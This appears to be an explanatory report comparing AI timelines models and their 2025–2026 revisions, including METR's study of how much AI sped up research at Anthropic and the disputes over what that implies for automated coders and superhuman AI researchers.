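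Extra coding labour helps less and less because the chips available for experiments become the limit. Better research taste still helps because it makes each experiment more useful. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from experiments as a median one.

The fastest takeoffs usually involve improvements in taste that sustain themselves. Suppose that coding labour and chips stay fixed, and that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the value of an experiment by 2^m. If r is again the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, then

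time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r − m)

Progress accelerates if r × m is greater than 1. With Davidson's r of 1.25, m has to be above 0.8. If taste improves more slowly than that, takeoff stalls unless the company gets more chips.

In December the model, run with Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and because he thought a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

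### Why the first version gave later dates

The original model estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon trend. Users choose how fast the horizon is doubling now, whether later doublings get easier, and how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The predicted arrival date then depends on how fast effective compute grows.

In December, Lifland's own forecast ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th. Some of the gap between the old and new forecasts comes from the milestone, since the superhuman coder in *AI 2027* was somewhat more demanding than an Automated Coder. But the new model also gave a later date for the superhuman coder itself. With median inputs, it put the milestone in 2032, while the old simulations had put it in 2027 or 2028.

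The main reason was that the group now expected AI to help less before it could do all the coding. The new model calculates AI's contribution from coding labour and experiments, whereas the old simulations raised it along a preset curve. For example, if AI quadruples a company's coding labour but the company has no more chips for experiments, research effort only doubles, assuming labour and chips matter equally. If algorithms and computing each account for half of AI progress, as the old simulations assumed, overall progress is then 1.5 times as fast.

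Kokotajlo intuitively expected the Automated Coder within five years, but he relied mostly on the model. He saw two plausible obstacles: AI does not keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than they do. He was not sure AI had to overcome either one to greatly speed up AI research.

### April 2026: faster time horizons

The April revision used METR's updated task set and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also brought forward both forecasters' medians for TED-AI by about a year and a half.

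Kokotajlo had shortened both the horizon's doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder would need. A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. An illustrative one-hour horizon must double 12.6 times to reach his old threshold of three working years, or 6,000 hours. That takes 69 months at his old doubling time of 5.5 months and 50 months at his new one of 4 months. Reaching his new threshold of one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. The shorter doubling time shortens the forecast by 19 months, and the lower threshold by only six more. The full model doesn't use a plain exponential, and his median moved by about a year and a half.

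The group also took into account how popular coding agents had become. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

Some researchers at AI companies continued to predict automated research sooner than the group did, and the group gave this a little weight. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers' expecting one was slight evidence for it.

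### August 2026: uplift and revenue

Basing the forecast on time horizons has two serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters disagree about how much easier each doubling gets. In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue.

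They gave coding uplift the most weight. In the simple version, the wait for an Automated Coder is

months = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the Automated Coder, and d is the number of months it takes for uplift minus one to double. The formula subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's medians of 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d give his date of May 2028.

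The table changes one of these inputs at a time, using other figures the authors considered.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

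Using 4, the average from Anthropic's staff, instead of 1.2, the top of METR's range for developers, moves the date by 20 months. The last row uses the full model's median for U. Kokotajlo chose a lower value because the model doesn't allow for companies using AI to do coding tasks that people would do more efficiently.

The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of progress, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought the gain was growing more slowly.

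Exaggeration by the staff wouldn't necessarily distort the doubling time. If people always report twice the true gain, the reported gain takes the same time to double as the true gain. A bigger problem is that the earlier survey's figure was the median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later survey's was a geometric mean.

The full model calculates uplift from the share of coding tasks that AI can do. This share follows an S-shaped curve:

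share = A ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is capability, k sets how steep the curve is, x₀ marks its midpoint and A is the level at which it flattens out. The model sets A slightly above 1 and caps the share at 100%. If A were exactly 1, people would always remain better than AI at some coding tasks. Uplift grows almost exponentially for a while, then faster as AI approaches the Automated Coder.

The revenue method estimates how much a leading AI developer would earn when it had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by 15 points a year, so if both trends continued, revenue would grow tenfold every year. The authors expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They acknowledged that revenue depends on more than capability, including profit margins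 and how much computing a company devotes to serving customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. This made him slightly more confident in the forecast. The agreement is only modest evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share the same projections of computing and research. The authors admitted that they might have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs.

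| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

These are the authors' all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median is one month earlier than his model result because he also considered how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*. If events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. His median is also about six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift formula, probably because the full model lets AI speed up research.

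Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. He thought unreliable reasoning or poor alignment with what users want might keep AI from replacing programmers even after its technical skills were good enough. On the other hand, early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

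The August version also had a somewhat slower takeoff. Earlier versions applied each software improvement immediately, but a real company has to train a new model to benefit from it. The authors had overlooked this delay in the original and added it in August. Halstead also gave a quarter of his runs a minimum takeoff of six months, in case there were other delays like it.

They also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already assumed this, but the group had implied in its supplementary material that it had allowed for government action and other slowdowns. Anyone predicting when the milestone will actually arrive therefore has to add their own estimate of how much governments or companies will slow development.

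### METR's study of Anthropic

All three methods had to estimate AI's effect on research from outside the companies doing it. METR was able to study it from inside Anthropic. The company has a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached the threshold and invited METR to look into the claim. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

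Four METR researchers worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and published their report on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of how much Anthropic spent running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to METR's account, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

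For their main measurement, the researchers used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubling, with its wider range of 1.3 to 3, applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

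The result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier estimate, published with the Claude Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models. thezvi noted that, based on the released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos but had otherwise continued at its old rate.

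METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought these could not explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably contributed heavily in late 2025. Staff said AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions.

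The most dramatic figure in the report came from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

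METR also warned that it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration if further automation is already increasing it. The researchers found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they were not confident in this conclusion, and their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

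Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions to METR's roughly 100-page report removed much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

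Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up its research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Critics quoted by Mother Jones also questioned how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed much more concrete evidence.

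### November 2026: the model misses

Attributing 80% of the measured acceleration to AI gives about the same 1.7-fold effect that Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing. If algorithms account for half of overall progress and computing grows as before, algorithmic progress has to be 2.4 times as fast. Researchers' productivity has to rise even more if they must share the same chips for experiments.

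Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given so large an effect less than a 4% chance in August. If METR is right, the group went too far in December when it reduced how much it expected AI to help before full automation.

The authors calculated new dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
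| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives one date with uncertainty in the inputs and another without it. The fourth method gives December if the staff's reported productivity gains are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful automation a year earlier and all the speedup has come since. Davidson's simple model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff and predicts superintelligence in about a year.

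Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent. But the first and third do not assume that automation will speed up progress any further, and both still point to 2027 if AI keeps improving at its recent rate.

The earliest date is the median from a filtered set of runs. The model and its input ranges were unchanged, but the set included only runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because in most of the remaining runs the speedup had grown even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

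Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is right but its inputs are uncertain. Here it discarded more than 96% of the runs even from Kokotajlo's distribution, so the answer depends on unusual combinations of inputs. If the model left out something that caused the acceleration, the surviving runs may match November for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what comes next. The headline filter also depends on the 1.7 figure being right. If the true acceleration was 1.3, near the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's effect was only about 1.2.

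The authors don't know why the model missed. They considered changing both the inputs and the model itself, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Others were surprised too. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the evidence was not entirely new, because Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before the METR report.

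Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors urged companies and governments to slow down, but their forecasts of 2027 assume no deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* agreed with moving the forecasts earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

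Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data on real work at OpenAI and Google. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. AI could also be improving very quickly on the well-specified tasks in Anthropic's index and more slowly on messy research.

### Tadepalli's objections

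Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later changed his mind about what they implied. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people had shortened their timelines too quickly.

One of Tadepalli's main objections is that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. He thought it extremely likely that Anthropic had given its researchers more chips for experiments, since a company has good reason to do so when its researchers become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's contribution to researchers' work does not change. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 attributable to AI and all other causes.

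This matters more for the filtered runs, which depend on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Extending recent progress in a straight line doesn't require knowing the cause, as long as Anthropic can keep adding experimental compute at the same rate.

Tadepalli also doubted that researchers had become as productive as the polls suggested. In his explainer, he had calculated that making each researcher seven times as fast would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later reasoned that if the sevenfold figure were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he suspected that its researchers would disagree. Adding researchers helps less than making each one faster, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. His numbers fit a rule in which matching a sevenfold speedup takes 7², or 49, times as many people.

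OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, researchers would be working only 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli suspected that people give larger numbers when asked for a multiple than when asked for a percentage. Someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent gain of 1,100%.

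The OpenAI survey probably understates AI's total effect because it compares new models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, instead of with no AI. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be larger than the survey implied, but not by much. His two calculations also do not fully explain METR's result. Together, extra experimental compute and the smaller productivity gain would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is within METR's broad range of 1.3 to 3 but below the interval for its benchmark measurement. METR had not relied heavily on the polls, so discrediting them weakens its estimate less than it weakens forecasts that extrapolate from staff reports.

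He took Google DeepMind's recent progress as further evidence that AI-assisted research does not give a decisive advantage. Six months earlier, its public models had been far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its new Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models were performing very well on benchmarks. He asked how a company with weaker internal models had caught up if better internal AI mattered most. He accepted that DeepMind was probably still behind on unreleased models, so comparing public models cannot settle the question.

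Tadepalli pointed out that even if AI automates AI research in 2027, it may not soon match top experts in every other field. People with longer timelines often expect that later step to take years, because AI would have to collect data and learn skills outside its own development. METR did not study that step. The AI Futures Model includes it, but its authors describe their conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough. Their forecast for TED-AI therefore has much weaker support than the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

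## METR's eight-parameter model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a much simpler version of the AI Futures Model. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons and research taste. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research and development by 2032, but Kwa put little weight on the exact date because he had not thought much about the parameter values. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented the model as one researcher's work.

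At 99% automation, people still do one in every hundred research tasks. Kwa did not separate coding from research judgement, so the milestone roughly matches either the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher. The model does not forecast how fast AI improves after that point.

### The equations

Research output, R, depends on people and chips:

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumed that AI does its share fast enough never to delay the research, so people can concentrate on the rest. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help.

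Software efficiency, S, improves as a result:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. At β = 0.65, research output has to rise 1.57-fold with each doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate steady.

The last equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

C × S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa chose this curve because it is simple and because he expected that, once AI was doing most of the work, each gain in capability would automate a constant fraction of what remained.

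| Parameter | What it sets | Value or range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S | Software progress in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| f in January 2026 | Share of tasks already automated | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | How slowly automation rises with effective compute | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| α ÷ (α + ζ) | Weight of labour relative to computing | 0.12 to 0.35 |
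| α + ζ | Combined effect of adding labour and computing | 0.8 to 1 |
| L | Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |

The ranges are educated guesses, based partly on other timelines models. The next table uses the midpoints of two ranges, 37.5% for the starting share and 2.85 for 1/v, to show how much effective compute each level of automation requires.

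| Share of tasks automated | Human labour per remaining task | Effective compute (January 2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 1.6x | 1 |
| 50% | 2x | 4 |
| 90% | 10x | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100x | 2 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000x | 1.5 billion |

If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, it will have grown 2-million-fold after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later, mainly because he assumed that growth in chips and staff would slow after 2029.

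With middle values for the exponents (α = 0.21 and ζ = 0.69), automating 99% of tasks raises research output only 2.6-fold, while a hundredfold increase in computing raises it 24-fold. A takeoff driven by software alone, which the AI Futures Model allows, is impossible in METR's model. If chips and staff stay fixed and AI does nearly all the tasks, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(vα − β), so progress accelerates only if v × α is greater than β. The highest value of v × α in Kwa's ranges is 0.23, and the lowest β is 0.3.

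### What the runs show

Kwa's graphs show 40 runs with randomly drawn inputs, and most runs reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. METR's note gives the median date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. In the runs, research output typically rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, and software efficiency rises at least 1,000-fold. Kwa thought this would clearly be transformative, even if AI never did all the research or developed superhuman research taste.

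Even the two most influential inputs, β and 1/v, move the median date by only a few years. The median is still 2034 if β is 0.9, and it reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. The relative weight of labour and computing matters little because both grow quickly. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it.

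His claim that a later date would require both slow automation and a high β seems too strong, because his own analysis gives 2036 or later when 1/v alone is above 3.6. His range for 1/v goes up to 4.2, and his colleague David Rein thought the lower end should be 2.1 instead of 1.5.

### Which assumptions are conservative

Kwa called three of his assumptions deliberately conservative, meaning that they should make the date later:

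- Software progress does not get an extra boost from time horizons growing faster than exponentially.
- AI never automates all of the research. In the AI Futures Model, it can eventually do all the coding.
- Extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for too little on the others. The larger model allows a little of this substitution.

Other choices make the date earlier. Kwa acknowledged that his formula lets computing substitute for scarce labour more easily than the larger model does. Lifland had avoided that formula because it implies that infinite computing would produce infinite progress, which he considered implausible. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant years, too little to affect the results much.

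The assumption that AI never slows down the tasks it has automated should also make the forecast date earlier, because automated tasks in the larger model start out only somewhat faster than human work. Software growth of 5x a year is also faster than the 3x in Epoch AI's data. With 3x, the simple calculation above gives early 2033 instead of autumn 2031.

### From 2028 to 2049

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model was its "doubling difficulty growth factor", which can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A value of 1 means every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard, and a value of 0.9 means each doubling is 10% easier than the last.

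The effect is so large because the larger model required a horizon that Kwa put at about 125 years of human work. Reaching it from an illustrative starting point of one hour takes about 18 doublings. These take just over eight years if each lasts 5.5 months, but just under four if the first lasts 5.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. Slower growth in chips and staff during the 2030s widens the gap, because any doublings that remain by then take longer.

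There is little evidence for choosing between these values. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* accepts that the time horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially, but points out that nobody has defined what a three-year horizon means. It could mean that an AI can finish a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do so alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so they cannot settle the question.

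Research speedup would be hard to estimate even from a well-measured horizon. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix. Kwa therefore preferred to start from uplift.

One of the larger model's authors replied that the parameter mattered less with his own inputs, because setting it to 1 gave a forecast of an Automated Coder in 2035. His range is narrower, but two forecasters who use the same model and the same value for this parameter can therefore disagree by 14 years.

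### Simple or detailed

Kwa accepted that some complexity is necessary and that a complex model can be more accurate, but he worried that it is also harder to understand, more sensitive to modelling choices and more likely to fit noise. A reader can check much of the eight-parameter model's argument on paper. The larger model's developers have replied that only some of their parameters matter much. The five main sliders on their website control the most important ones, and visitors can switch off some of the other features.

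The simple model omits research taste, the main source of fast takeoffs in the larger model, and Kwa acknowledged that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts.

In the comments on METR's note, one of the larger model's authors called the simple model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain. Another reader objected that removing an uncertain parameter does not make the future more certain, and that precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa replied that modellers should not artificially widen their ranges to match their overall views. He thought they should instead ask which missing factors explained the difference and whether those factors were worth adding. That is reasonable for someone building a model, but anyone using its dates still has to account for the missing uncertainty.

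They also disagreed about whether uplift narrows the forecast. Kwa argued that uplift already made dates in the late 2040s less likely. He started from the larger model's published uplift of 1.6 for early 2026, which in his equations means AI could do 37.5% of the research. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, it was rising fast enough to reach 95% before about 2045.

The larger model's author was sceptical because there was little evidence about current uplift or its trend. He also corrected the uplift figure from 1.6 to 1.8. In Kwa's calculation, this small change reduces the effective compute needed for 95% automation about a hundredfold, which brings the date forward by nearly two years if effective compute grows 13x a year. The correction strengthens Kwa's case against very late dates, but it also supports the scepticism, because nobody could measure uplift precisely enough to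 tell 1.6 from 1.8.

Another commenter added more bottlenecks to Kwa's model and found they delayed the result by only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing seemed to matter more. Kwa agreed that the curve was very important and asked for ideas on measuring it.

He and the detailed model's author agreed that uplift might become a better basis for forecasts than time horizons by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues made uplift the basis of their main method in August, which brought the detailed model closer to the simple one on this point.

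### How the inputs look after November 2026

Kwa's view of uplift had changed by the summer. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

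The estimate barely depends on how well coding can substitute for other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across the plausible range. If the two substitute poorly, AI must have made coding extremely fast for researchers to produce eight times as much code, and they have gained time for everything else. If they substitute well, researchers have shifted towards coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same output.

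Kwa's central estimate was lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. AI may also write longer code for the same job, and adjusting for this based on an early METR trial lowers the estimate to around 2. Kwa stressed that the assumptions were his own and that some of his colleagues disagreed.

The July figure measures how much faster each researcher works, whereas the February input measures uplift as if the company had hired more researchers. The larger model squares a speedup to convert it into an equivalent number of researchers, so a 2.5-fold speedup is equivalent to having about six times as many researchers. This implies that AI could do 84% of the work, but even the fastest settings in Kwa's February ranges reach only about 70% by mid-2026.

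The July note also casts doubt on one of the three conservative assumptions, that extra coding cannot make up at all for a shortage of other research work. If that were true, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled Anthropic's code output, and an eightfold increase would be impossible unless much of the new code is padding or of little use.

METR's November findings imply that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's February equations give a speedup of only about 1.1 by that date with middle values, and about 1.5 with the fastest values. Reaching 1.7 would require AI to do at least 90% of the research, which is hard to reconcile with staff telling METR that AI mostly assists people.

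The simple model therefore appears to have missed in the same direction as the detailed one. Kwa's July estimate was closer. Under a rule of thumb from Greenblatt, research speed rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.5 gives a speedup of about 1.7. But if Tadepalli is right that AI's effect is much smaller and more computing for experiments explains part of the acceleration, the February ranges may not be far wrong.

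Kwa had not published a revised forecast by 22 November, when METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, still had only the February version. A rough substitute is to put the later estimates into the simple calculation that gave autumn 2031. The faster growth rate in the table applies METR's 1.9-fold acceleration to effective compute, and the dates leave out any slowdown in chips or staff after 2029.

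| Share automated in mid-2026 | 99% automation at the February growth rate | 99% automation with progress 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (treating 2.5 as the February kind of uplift) | Early 2031 | Late 2028 |
| 84% (converting it first) | Late 2029 | Early 2028 |

These dates come from applying one leading company's figures to a model of AI research in general, with 1/v kept at 2.85, which is still a guess. Kwa had suggested estimating 1/v from repeated uplift studies, but he could not test the model against the past because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

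## What the simulators share and where they differ

The six models forecast different events and treat investment and AI's help with research differently. The dates in the table are medians, except for GATE's, which come from its default run.

| Model | Milestone | Basis of the requirement | Investment | AI's help with research | Headline date (published) | Most influential parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
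| Bio Anchors | One trained model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | Comparisons with brains and evolution | Assumed | Left out | 2052 (2020) | Effective horizon length |
| Full Takeoff Model | AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks | Adjusted version of Bio Anchors | Assumed, faster after "wake-up" | Calculated | 2043 (2023) | Training requirement |
| GATE | AI that can do all economic tasks, including physical ones | Bio Anchors | Calculated | Calculated, through research budgets | 2035 or 2040 (2025) | Training requirement and FLOP gap |
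| AI 2027 coding forecast | Superhuman coder | METR's time horizons, or RE-Bench plus remaining gaps | Assumed | Assumed curve | August 2027 or December 2028, Lifland's inputs (April 2025) | How much easier each doubling gets |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder; Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's time horizons; uplift and revenue added in August 2026 | Assumed | Calculated | Coder: late 2030, Lifland's inputs (December 2025). Researcher: February 2027, filtered runs (November 2026) | How much easier each doubling gets |
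| METR's eight-parameter model | AI that does 99% of AI research and development | Share of research AI already does, plus an automation curve | Assumed | Calculated | 2032 (February 2026) | Slope of the automation curve, and how fast improvements get harder to find |

The last column is only a rough guide. Davidson ranked his inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff, not on the arrival date. Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, but the growth rates turned out to matter more.

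### Matching the milestones

The dates fall from 2052 at the top of the table to 2027 at the bottom, partly because some milestones are easier to reach. An Automated Coder only has to write software. METR's 99% milestone adds most of the other work in AI research, Davidson's covers all cognitive work, and GATE's includes physical work too. If an Automated Coder arrived in 2030 and full automation in 2040, the AI Futures Model and GATE could both be right. Cotra's milestone has no fixed place in this order because she defined it by its effect on the world, and she later decided that automating AI research might be enough.

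Comparing forecasts for the same milestone can also show a larger disagreement than the headline dates suggest. The headline dates of the AI 2027 forecast and the first AI Futures Model are two or three years apart, but the newer model's date is for an easier milestone. Their dates for the same milestone, a superhuman coder, are four or five years apart.

Forecasts can be compared directly only if they predict the same event. Epoch AI warned readers that the forecasts it averaged defined the event in different ways. After METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi pointed out that people announcing new timelines were talking about different milestones. The conditions have to match as well. The AI Futures Model's dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Davidson's milestone counts work that AI could do even if no employer uses it.

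METR's milestone lies somewhere between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. Its median of 2032 is within two years of the AI Futures Model's late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Kwa based his ranges partly on other timelines models, so the two dates are not independent and their closeness is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Common inputs

Most of the models use effective compute as a common unit. Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE measure their requirements in it, while the AI Futures Model and METR's model use it to project how capable AI will become. The AI 2027 forecast is a partial exception because it counts months at the 2024 rate of progress, then adjusts them for changes in computing and algorithms.

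METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds to the usual definition the condition that a team using the older algorithms gets about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

The definition also requires a way to tell when two models perform equally well, which is hard if they are very different. Researchers have often compared how well models predict text, but this misses improvements that come after the main training, such as learning to reason step by step. The survey instead used a hypothetical panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. Cotra's main source used image recognition, and the AI Futures Project has used time horizons. A tenfold gain in effective compute may therefore mean different things in different simulators.

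The models also all assume smooth growth. Davidson's "wake-up" makes spending grow faster, but none of the models includes a sudden breakthrough, so forecasters who expect one have to widen their own ranges afterwards.

Recent data on this are mixed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic over roughly the same period. Part of that may have come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, but they left open how much AI had contributed.

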